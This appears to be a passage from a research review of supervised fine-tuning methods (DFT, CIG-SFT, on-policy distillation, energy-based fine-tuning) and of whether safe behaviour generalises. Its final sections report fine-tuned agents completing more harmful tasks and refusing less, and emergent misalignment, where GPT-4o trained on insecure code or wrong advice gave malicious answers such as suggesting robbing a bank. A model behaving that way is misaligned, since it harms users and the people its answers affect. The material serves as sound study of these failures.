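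Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) used this idea to challenge the on-policy explanation in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons and added SFT runs with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Smaller batches give the model more updates in the same number of passes through the data, which helps make up for the smaller steps from the lower learning rate. Each cell shows the change on the new task, then the average change on other tests, in percentage points.

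| Model and new task | SFT, original style | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

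Gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in every case. With these settings, SFT caused no more forgetting than GRPO in the 8-billion-parameter model, although it improved instruction following less. The smaller model still kept more of its old abilities with GRPO. For the runs on the larger model that followed the original setup, Joshi and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, taken from the code Chen's team released. The paper by Chen's team gives a rate ten times lower, so it is unclear which rate produced the published results.

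Joshi and colleagues also got a different result in chemistry from Shenfeld and colleagues, who had found that a 7-billion-parameter model could reach high accuracy only with a substantial loss on other tests. In Joshi and colleagues' best-balanced SFT run, a Qwen model of that size gained 34.6 points in chemistry and lost 1.4 on other tests.

Some of the forgetting may be a failure to use knowledge the model still has. At the highest learning rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written response and by 3 to 8 on tests with fixed answer options. This does not prove that the knowledge survived, because the written tests also cover different abilities, such as programming and refusing harmful requests. The unreadable answers that Huan and colleagues reported after mathematics training may also have come from a failure to use remaining knowledge.

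The most controlled test is in Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar's *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026). They trained a small Llama model to match a larger one's next-token probabilities, and varied which model wrote the responses, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, average scores on old abilities changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and it made little difference which model had written the responses.

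This is strong evidence that on-policy data alone does not prevent forgetting. It is weaker evidence about ordinary SFT, because the student learned from the teacher's full probability distributions and both models came from the same family. A teacher with a very different writing style might have caused more forgetting.

### What gentler training costs

A small learning rate does not always teach the new task as well as a larger one. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned Galician, a language spoken in north-western Spain. Lowering the rate reduced the average drop in general test scores from 14.3 points to 0.7, but the model's win rate against its starting version, adjusted for ties, fell from 89.0% to 77.5%.

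Joshi and colleagues found a similar limit with questions from the American bar exam. The SFT run with the best overall balance gained 23.3 points on these questions but lost 9.9 across other tests, with a drop of about 19 in mathematics. An on-policy method, which trains on the model's own responses, gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, so it still helped when the new task required a larger change.

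Developers also have to find a suitable rate. Joshi and colleagues could not detect forgetting from the training loss or from how far the weights had moved, so they had to test the old abilities. In their experiments, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts led them to the same settings as testing all nine categories. Severe forgetting remains common without such checks, and *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general abilities.

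The settings that protect old abilities may not help new skills transfer to other tasks. Ren and colleagues found that a smaller learning rate weakened transfer from mathematics to programming. In Piskorz and colleagues' experiments, training on the student's own responses did little to prevent forgetting but improved accuracy on harder versions of the Countdown number game.

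## Can a different loss or the model's own answers fix the weakness?

Varied prompts and larger sets of responses improve SFT by changing its data. Other researchers keep the prompts and demonstrations but change the training step. Some weight each token of the demonstration differently in the loss, and others have the model write part or all of the text it learns from. Both approaches have raised scores in mathematics and programming, but most of the tests used new or harder problems in the subject the model had trained on.

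### SFT written as reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, a paper presented at ICLR 2026, argue that ordinary SFT amounts to RL with a badly designed reward. In RL, the model samples a response *y* to a prompt *x*, and training moves the weights in the direction

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward, and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) is the direction that makes the response more probable. SFT moves the weights along ∇ log π(*y*\* | *x*), where *y*\* is the demonstration. To compare the two, Wu and colleagues write the SFT direction as a sum over all possible responses, in which every term except the demonstration's is zero. They then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability for that response:

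$$\nabla\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x)=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^{*}]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

A sum weighted by π(*y* | *x*) is an average over the model's own samples, so

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^{*}]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the RL formula with a particular reward. The exact demonstration gets a reward of 1 divided by its probability, and every other response gets zero. "It is Canberra", which the model in the earlier example would write about 9% of the time, gets a reward of about 12. A demonstration with a probability of 0.01 gets 100.

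Wu and colleagues say that these large rewards produce excessively large gradients and unstable training, but their algebra, though correct, does not establish this. A reward of 100 that the model would receive once in 100 samples averages 1, and SFT computes that average directly, without sampling. The gradient on a correct token's logit has a magnitude of one minus the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1. The derivation does show a real difference between SFT and RL. SFT strongly reinforces tokens to which the model assigns low probability, while RL rarely reinforces them because the model rarely generates them.

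### Weighting each token by its own probability

Wu and colleagues cancel the division by multiplying the loss by the probability. A response with thousands of tokens has a probability close to zero, which would leave almost nothing to learn from, so they apply the correction to each token separately. They call the method Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\sum_{t}\mathrm{sg}[p_t]\,\log p_t$$

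Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the model's probability for the correct token, and sg marks the value inside the brackets as a constant when computing the gradient. Without sg, training could lower the loss on an unlikely token by making it even less likely, because −*p* log *p* approaches zero as *p* does. With sg, the gradient is the same as for the loss −*p*, so DFT optimises the probability of each correct token instead of the log-probability that SFT optimises.

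A token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of its former weight, so the push on its logit drops from 0.99 to 0.0099. In the Canberra example, the push on "Canberra" drops from 0.8 to 0.16 and the push on "is" drops from 0.5 to 0.25, so the routine word now gets a stronger push than the answer.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics solutions and averaged each model's scores over five mathematics tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an Alibaba model pretrained heavily on mathematics, scored 15.9% before training, 18.0% after SFT and 31.6% after DFT. The 7-billion-parameter version rose from 21.3% to 23.6% with SFT and to 37.2% with DFT. With the smaller model, DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates they tried, so a badly chosen rate does not explain the difference.

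Weighting the loss by the probability of the whole response, as the derivation suggests, left the smaller model at 15.8%. The gains therefore depend on weighting it token by token, which treats each token as a separate one-step task that starts from correct text.

Part of the benefit may come from giving less weight to poor demonstrations. The solutions came from NuminaMath, the collection that lowered a Qwen model's scores in Ren and colleagues' experiment. When Wu and colleagues trained the smaller model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, ordinary SFT reached 29.2%, nearly as much as DFT had achieved with the NuminaMath data. With these better solutions, DFT still raised the score further, to 38.2%.

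### When the unlikely token is the lesson

A model may assign a token low probability because the demonstration is badly written or because the token carries information the model hasn't learned. DFT reduces the token's weight in both cases. Wu and colleagues tested both methods on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had asked. SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. They conclude that DFT tends to reinforce the model's existing predictions, and they recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

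Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied when each loss works best. They used a family of losses that includes both:

$$f_\alpha(p)=\frac{1-p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches 0, this loss becomes the ordinary log loss, and at α = 1 it has the same gradient as DFT. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size *p*<sup>α</sup>(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* = α/(α + 1). It is therefore largest for the least likely tokens under log loss, for tokens with a probability of 0.5 at α = 1, and for tokens with a probability of about 0.91 at α = 10.

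They compared the losses on subjects that pretraining had covered to different degrees. As a rough measure of coverage, they used the average probability the model assigned to the correct tokens before fine-tuning.

| Task and model | Average probability before training | Score with log loss | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
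| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0% |

The puzzles involve words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. Only one model showed a large difference in exact answers. The other three solved at most 1.3% of the puzzles with log loss and none with α = 1, but the wrong answers of all three were closer to the right ones with log loss. Log loss also did better when Li and colleagues trained models to follow instructions in languages with little training data.

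The best loss can also depend on the model's size. On general instruction data, log loss worked better for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, while the α = 1 loss worked better for one with 14 billion. Measuring the average probability before training can suggest which loss to try, but it can mislead if the model is confidently wrong.

In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did better when trained only on the 10% of tokens it already predicted best than with ordinary SFT on all tokens. The model could already predict most of what those tokens contained, which suggests that much of the gain came from making existing skills more reliable.

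### Measuring what the prompt contributes

Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, try to distinguish useful unlikely tokens from unhelpful ones. Their method, CIG-SFT, is named after conditional information gain, the amount that the prompt adds to what the earlier tokens already reveal. Before training, the starting model predicts every token of the demonstration twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The earlier tokens of the demonstration stay the same. If the two probabilities are *p* and *p*<sup>−</sup>, the token's score is

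$$c=\frac{\log p-\log p^{-}}{-\log p^{-}}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0. The score is the share of the token's surprise, or negative log probability, that the prompt removes. During training, the weight of the token is

$$w=\frac{p_\theta\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}{1+p_\theta\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}$$

where *p<sub>θ</sub>* is the current model's probability for the token, and λ, which Gu and colleagues set to 0.3, limits how far each update moves the model.

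Suppose the starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.2 with the question about Australia and 0.0001 without it. The score is then 0.83, and the first update has a weight of 0.75, compared with 0.2 in DFT. If "is" has a probability of 0.5 with or without the question, its score and weight are both zero.

Gu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 30,000 NuminaMath solutions and sampled 16 answers to each problem in six mathematics tests:

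| Training | Average success, 1.5B model | Solved at least once, 1.5B model | Average success, 7B model | Solved at least once, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 55.6% |
| SFT | 13.8% | 42.3% | 19.7% | 49.4% |
| DFT | 26.3% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 51.1% |
| CIG-SFT | 31.5% | 58.6% | 38.5% | 63.5% |

DFT made the models more consistent on problems they could solve, which greatly improved their average success, but it slightly reduced the number of problems they solved at least once. CIG-SFT improved both average success and the number solved at least once, although the paper gives one of the smaller model's scores as 58.6% in one place and 56.7% in another. Two RL methods, GRPO and DAPO, raised that model's average success to 28.0% and 30.5%. CIG-SFT averaged 31.0% over five runs, so its lead over DAPO is small.

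The extra time is modest. On the smaller model, SFT and DFT each took 1.58 hours, and CIG-SFT needed another 0.48 hours to score the tokens beforehand.

CIG-SFT probably does not solve the problem of teaching a model new facts, because the scores come from the starting model. If a country moved its capital after pretraining ended, a question about that country might hardly raise the model's probability for the new city. The city's name would then score close to zero and have almost no effect on training. Gu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and programming, but not on teaching new facts.

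### Learning from the student's own text

These losses leave the prefixes unchanged, so the model gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes.

DAgger, an older method from robotics and games, gives the learner that practice. In the version Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, the learner acts, and an expert says what it should have done in each situation it reached. The learner then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. For a language model, the expert would read "It is Sydney" and supply the best continuation, perhaps a correction. Having people do this for thousands of drafts would be expensive.

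Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, needs no expert. It mixes the model's own predictions into the correct input, more often as training goes on. However, the targets still come from the original demonstration, so they don't show the model how to correct its mistakes. If "Sydney" replaces "Canberra" in the input, the next target is still the end marker, and the model learns to stop after a wrong answer.

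On-policy distillation returns to DAgger's idea, with a stronger model as the expert. The student writes a response, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. Liu and colleagues give the usual score for a token:

$$r_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the student writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.6 and the teacher assigns it 0.02, the score is about −3.4, and training makes the word less likely. If the student writes "Canberra" with a probability of 0.2 and the teacher assigns it 0.97, the score is about +1.6. The teacher also scores whatever follows "Sydney". If the student sometimes corrects itself and the teacher assigns the correction a higher probability than the student does, training makes these corrections more common. This version cannot reinforce a correction that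 the student never writes, but a version that compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary can do so.

A student gets the best possible average score by matching the teacher exactly. But in some of Liu and colleagues' most successful runs, which used the scores of only one or two tokens per response, the student moved further from the teacher by this measure. Imitation therefore cannot fully explain the gains.

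The choice of teacher also affects whether on-policy distillation works. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the student and teacher must reason in compatible ways, and the teacher must have abilities that the student's earlier training did not provide, not just a higher test score.

On-policy distillation takes more compute than SFT because the student has to write new responses throughout training and the teacher has to process them. It can still take much less compute than RL. According to Alibaba's Qwen3 report, cited in Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), it gave better results than RL in about a tenth of the computing time.

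The teacher can also be the same model with more information. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher sees a demonstration in its prompt and the student does not. On questions about newly taught facts, this method was 89% accurate by a strict standard, compared with 80% for SFT. On questions about those facts that the researchers classed as out-of-distribution, it was almost always right, while SFT did much worse. So DFT's trouble with new facts is not shared by every method that stays close to the model's own behaviour; here, the teacher's prompt supplied the missing knowledge.

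### Sampling one token or eight

Generating complete responses is slow, so some methods sample only a small part of each one. *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) samples 256 candidates for the next token at every position in a demonstration. A candidate that matches the demonstration earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −0.1. The next position starts from the correct text, so the model still gets no practice at recovering from its mistakes.

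One-token rollout is very close to DFT. Without the penalty, the correct token's weight is the share of samples that match it, which is an estimate of its probability. If the method sampled from the model's ordinary probabilities, the penalty would on average only multiply DFT's gradient by 1.1. One-token rollout samples from somewhat flattened probabilities, so the two methods are not identical. In Ming and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, removing the penalty left the average mathematics score at 45.6% and lowered the programming score only from 68.5% to 67.8%, although they consider the penalty crucial.

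One-token rollout beat SFT on the mathematics average for all five models trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The gains ranged from 1.2 to 8.6 points. Training Qwen2.5-7B took 2 hours and 7 minutes with one-token rollout, compared with 2 hours and 6 minutes with SFT, and used about 4% more memory.

Energy-based fine-tuning goes a little further from the correct text. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, start from points in a demonstration and have the model write several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the starting model turns every continuation into a list of numbers, called features, taken from its internal activations. Each continuation *ŷ<sub>j</sub>* then earns the reward

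$$r_j=2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(y)-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\phi(\hat y_k)$$

where φ gives the features, *y* is the real continuation and *n* is the number of samples. The first term rewards similarity to the real text. The second penalises similarity to the other samples, which discourages the model from always writing the same thing. "It's Canberra" can earn a good reward when the demonstration has "It is Canberra", because the features depend on more than the exact words. SFT would lower the probability of the contraction.

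Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 Python programming questions with solutions. On similar questions, the model scored 48.4% before training, 48.3% after SFT, 53.5% after RL with automatic tests of the code, and 54.8% after energy-based fine-tuning. Each method's score is its best from several settings. Energy-based fine-tuning also worked on raw Python code without tests, which this kind of RL needs. It is slower per update than SFT and needs the frozen copy, and the researchers have tried it only on models with up to 7 billion parameters.

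### Which gains were on unseen tasks

Papers on these methods sometimes call competition problems out-of-distribution. These problems are often harder than the training examples, but they still test a model on mathematics after training it on mathematics. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, CIG-SFT beat SFT by 18.8 points on the six mathematics tests and by 9.4 points on new problems from the training collection. The advantage therefore extended to mathematics problems from other sources, but CIG-SFT had no advantage on four tests of general knowledge and common sense.

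The table gives the tests that went furthest from the training data. The rows for one-token rollout are averages over the five models.

| Method and training data | Test | Before training | SFT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFT, general requests | Python programming | 62.2% | 54.9% | 67.7% |
| One-token rollout, mathematics | Programming | 53.5% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| One-token rollout, mathematics | General reasoning | 23.5% | 26.0% | 26.9% |
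| Energy-based fine-tuning, Python | Eight other programming languages | 50.6% | 46.5% | 52.4% |
| CIG-SFT, mathematics | Knowledge and common sense | 56.1% | 55.9% | 55.9% |

DFT has the largest gain in the table, but programming may not have been wholly new to the model used, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Alibaba had pretrained it for programming, and the fine-tuning data covered many kinds of request. One-token rollout provides the clearest test of transfer to another subject, and there it beat SFT by only about 2 points in programming and 1 in general reasoning. Ming and colleagues used different prompts for the untrained models, so the "before training" scores in those two rows are not a reliable baseline.

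A method may score higher than SFT only because it lost less of the base model's performance. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) therefore distinguishes keeping that performance from improving on it. Energy-based fine-tuning scored 5.9 points higher than SFT in the eight other programming languages, but 4.1 of those points came from SFT falling below the base model and 1.8 from energy-based fine-tuning improving on it. After training on clean, formal sentences, energy-based fine-tuning also translated informal Reddit comments better than SFT, but did about the same on film subtitles.

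Piskorz and colleagues found that in on-policy distillation, training on the student's own responses helped on harder Countdown puzzles, but the benefit did not reliably last after RL on checkable answers. A developer who plans to use RL afterwards may therefore gain little from the extra compute that on-policy distillation takes.

The main tests of the new losses and the short-rollout methods did not include a rule change like the one in Chu and colleagues' card game. Lin and colleagues traced the failure in that game to training prompts that never change, and reweighting tokens does not change the prompts. If a model that reads the rule and one that ignores it assign the same probabilities to every token in the training data, DFT and the other losses based on those probabilities score them equally. A new loss could still lead training towards the model that reads the rule, since RL brought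 some improvement with equally narrow prompts. To find out, researchers would have to run the card game with the new losses and the same training prompts.

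## Does safe behaviour carry over to new tasks?

An agent can learn to do a new task and still do it unsafely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause lies in the tasks themselves as well as training methods, because the safe action depends on the task in a more complicated way than an action that merely completes it. An agent that imitates a safe teacher therefore has more to learn from the same number of tasks than one that imitates a teacher that only completes them.

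### Why the safe action can change more sharply

Suppose a drone has to fly to a point behind a building. If the target moves a metre to the left, the straight route hardly changes, but the safe route, which goes round the building, can switch from the right side to the left. An agent that has practised straight routes to many targets can guess the routes to targets in between. Guessing a safe route from neighbouring ones may give a badly wrong answer near the point where the route changes sides.

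Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this idea for linear control, a standard engineering problem. The state *x* is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and it changes at each step according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t$$

where *u* is the agent's action, *w* is a disturbance such as wind, and *A*, *B* and *D* are fixed matrices. Each step costs *x*<sup>T</sup>*Qx* + *u*<sup>T</sup>*Ru*, which penalises both straying from zero and effort. The matrix *Q* is the task, because it sets how much each kind of straying matters. The teacher multiplies the state by a matrix *K*(*Q*) to get its action. The unsafe teacher's matrix minimises the average cost under random disturbances, and the safe teacher's minimises the cost under the worst disturbances of a given total size.

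A case with a single number as the state shows how the two teachers differ. Let *A* be 0.1, *B* 0.5 and *R* 1, and let the action be −*kx*. A share *c* = 0.1 − 0.5*k* of the state then remains after each step. As long as *c* is not negative, the two costs are proportional to

$$\text{average: }\frac{q+k^2}{1-c^2}\qquad\qquad\text{worst case: }\frac{q+k^2}{(1-c)^2}$$

When the task changes from *q* = 0.1 to *q* = 0.3, the unsafe teacher's best *k* rises from 0.005 to 0.014, while the safe teacher's rises from 0.056 to 0.167, an increase about twelve times as large. The unsafe teacher needs to correct little on any task, because random disturbances partly cancel out and the state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step even without control. The safe teacher has to counter the worst disturbance, which keeps pushing in one direction, and how strongly it should do so depends on *q*.

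The theorem compares Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of *K* is the largest change in *K*(*Q*) per unit of change in *Q*. Under certain conditions on the matrices,

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\|A\|\,(2+4\|B\|^2\|R^{-1}\|)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})$$

Here ‖·‖ is the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of *A*, *B* and *R* line up. With ‖*B*‖ = 0.5, ‖*R*<sup>−1</sup>‖ = 1 and α = 0.9, the guaranteed ratio is 4.9 if ‖*A*‖ is 0.05, but only 0.69 if ‖*A*‖ is 0.35. The ratio can be arbitrarily large for suitable matrices, but in some cases the theorem does not guarantee that the safe rule varies more. In simulations with randomly drawn matrices, the safe rule consistently varied more, even when the theorem's conditions failed.

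### A simulated quadcopter and a customer database

Slutzky and colleagues then trained agents to imitate each kind of teacher. In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to 30 training targets and 10 new ones. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another had trained against an adversary that pushed the quadcopter with a force of up to a fifth of its weight.

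In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, learned to create and update records in customer-management software through ordinary SFT on demonstrations from a teacher model, GPT-5.2. The safe version of the teacher had seven safety rules in its prompt. For example, it had to warn the user before saving personal data or entering a phone number that did not have ten digits. The student never saw the rules and could learn them only from demonstrations of 24 tasks. The test used six other tasks.

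| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Unsafe | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| Linear control | Safe | 0.02% | 40.2% |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids cubes | 0.006% | 1.4% |
| Quadcopter | Safe, resists pushes | 0.007% | 1.9% |
| Customer records | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |

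For linear control and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the agent's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action. For customer records, it is the share of the agent's actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. On the training tasks, the researchers tested the agents in situations they had not practised.

The customer-records agent did about equally well on familiar tasks with either teacher. On new tasks, its error rose by 1 point with the unsafe teacher and by 9 points with the safe one. But these errors measure disagreement with the teacher, not harm. A warning worded slightly differently from the teacher's counts as an error, and only the safe teacher had to write warnings. The quadcopter's error stayed below 2% even on new targets, and an error of that size doesn't necessarily take it into a forbidden cube.

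The customer-records data was also narrower than FLAN's or T0's, since all 24 training tasks used the same program. Slutzky and colleagues did not test whether hundreds of tasks would close the gap, or whether RL would do better than imitation.

### What a proof about linear control can show

The theorem suggests that poor learning in training is not the only reason safe behaviour fails to carry over to new tasks. In the setting it covers, the agent matches the teacher perfectly on every training task, yet the safe rule can still vary much more from task to task. The theorem does not directly show that the agent makes larger errors on new tasks. For that, Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier work that links a high Lipschitz constant to harder generalisation. The proof covers only disturbances, so it does not apply to forbidden regions like the building in the drone example.

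Language models differ from this setting in important ways. Prompts, unlike matrices, have no definite distance between them, and changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one. A pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge. "Warn the user before saving personal data" is a short rule that applies both to creating a contact and to updating an account. If a model already represents tasks in terms of such rules, the safe action might be easy to predict. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between task and safe action in this way. The proof therefore makes their explanation plausible for language models, but only experiments on language models can establish it.

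### Harmless training, harmful requests

Safety can also decline when the demonstrations contain nothing about safety. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on harmless examples of web browsing or programming. They then tested the models on other harmless tasks and on harmful ones that a safe agent should refuse. Each table cell shows the percentage before and after fine-tuning.

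| Model and training | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4 → 22.4 | 23.8 → 61.9 | 31.8 → 7.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5 → 17.0 | 27.0 → 54.0 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0 → 7.3 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 3.2 → 12.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.8 → 71.8 | 43.4 → 66.1 | 15.2 → 2.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.6 → 72.6 | 63.3 → 72.4 | 13.7 → 1.5 |
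| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.2 → 85.5 | 58.3 → 86.0 | 6.0 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, code | 41.1 → 70.2 | 30.1 → 42.0 | 40.1 → 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8 → 83.9 | 50.2 → 77.8 | 19.9 → 3.2 |

All eight fine-tuned models completed more harmful tasks, and six refused fewer. The other two were web agents that had refused almost nothing before fine-tuning. Part of the rise in harmful completions comes from skill, since a model has to be able to operate a website to misuse it. Skill can't explain the whole rise, because Llama completed the same number of harmless programming tasks after fine-tuning as before, but its harmful completions rose by 23 points.

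Fine-tuning may reduce refusals partly by changing how responses begin. Before fine-tuning, every refusal Llama gave on the web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model gave much higher probability to opening words that started the task. When Hahm and colleagues forced its responses to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, so fine-tuning had not erased its ability to refuse. But it also refused harmless requests, and its success on them fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. In programming, the same opening raised refusals of harmful tasks only from 2.6% to 11.1%. Better opening sentences, found by an automatic search, raised refusals by an average of 68 points on the web and 45 in programming, while lowering success on harmless tasks by about 2 points.

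This failure resembles the one in the card game, where the rule never changed during training. If every demonstration shows the request being carried out, a model that first checks whether the request is harmful gets the same loss as one that never checks. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, SFT on mathematics had a similar effect on safety, although the demonstrations contained no agent tasks.

Safety gains can survive later training. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and the safety gains persisted. They did the safety training in the agentic setting, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. This result is compatible with that of Hahm and colleagues, because they started from models whose developers had already trained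 them for chat.

### The same safety data in two model families

Safety demonstrations help some models more than others. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) fine-tuned two reasoning models on STAR-1, a set of safety examples with long chains of thought, and scored the models' replies to adversarial questions from 0 to 1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason from text generated by DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.39, while IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview gained 0.02. Granite started with a higher score but finished below Qwen, so it still had room to improve.

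Jia and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data, because DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the STAR-1 responses. To test this, they compared the 60% of tokens in each example to which each model assigned the lowest probabilities. These probabilities were higher for the DeepSeek-trained model than for Granite. This fits the results on mathematics, where models learned more from text close to their own. However, the cause remains uncertain because Granite also has a different architecture, which combines a transformer with Mamba, another type of network.

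The choice of dataset also mattered. Jia and colleagues tried three safety datasets on the DeepSeek-trained model. Only STAR-1 gave consistent gains, and another dataset lowered the score on explicit content from 0.52 to 0.49. In an initial comparison on the same model, SFT on STAR-1 improved safety and left mathematics performance about the same, while RL with STAR-1 improved both. They therefore recommend RL, although their RL also needed a safety reward, which SFT does not need.

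### Narrow bad examples that spread

In the experiments above, safe behaviour failed to spread or was lost, but harmful behaviour can spread to new tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers with hidden security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

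Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After SFT on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on a narrow subject was not enough to cause the problem. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as strongly, so the loss of learned refusals does not fully explain the effect.

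These results show that SFT can generalise. The models learned by imitating fixed responses on one subject, and their behaviour changed on very different ones. "Give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" fit the training data equally well, so the demonstrations alone do not determine how far the behaviour spreads. SFT produced something closer to the broad habit here, whereas in the card game it produced a narrow one.

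The size of the effect varies enormously between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If a model behaved badly at a rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r*′ afterwards, its score was

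$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Control models that had learned good answers to the same prompts scored near zero.

Ministral, at one extreme, also lost 6.7 points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. At the other extreme, the fine-tuning method applied to only part of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which may explain why so little changed. The insecure code that started this research had a weak effect on these models. On eight questions from Betley and colleagues' study, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00, but the discrimination score rose by 0.18.

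### Why bad behaviour might spread more easily

One possible reason for the contrast is that the tests differ in how specific the required behaviour is. A model counts as misaligned if it gives malicious answers of almost any kind, so a general change in attitude is enough. The customer-records agent had to give a particular warning immediately before a particular action, so even a model with a strong general tendency towards caution could fail.

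Another explanation is that the model already learned the bad behaviour in pretraining, where the text includes villains and criminals and the model learns to predict what they would say. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active had responded most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened this feature in the original model, it gave misaligned answers, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. On this account, the simplest way for the model to predict thousands of bad answers is to write as a bad character, and it then writes as that character on other topics too, such as money and power.

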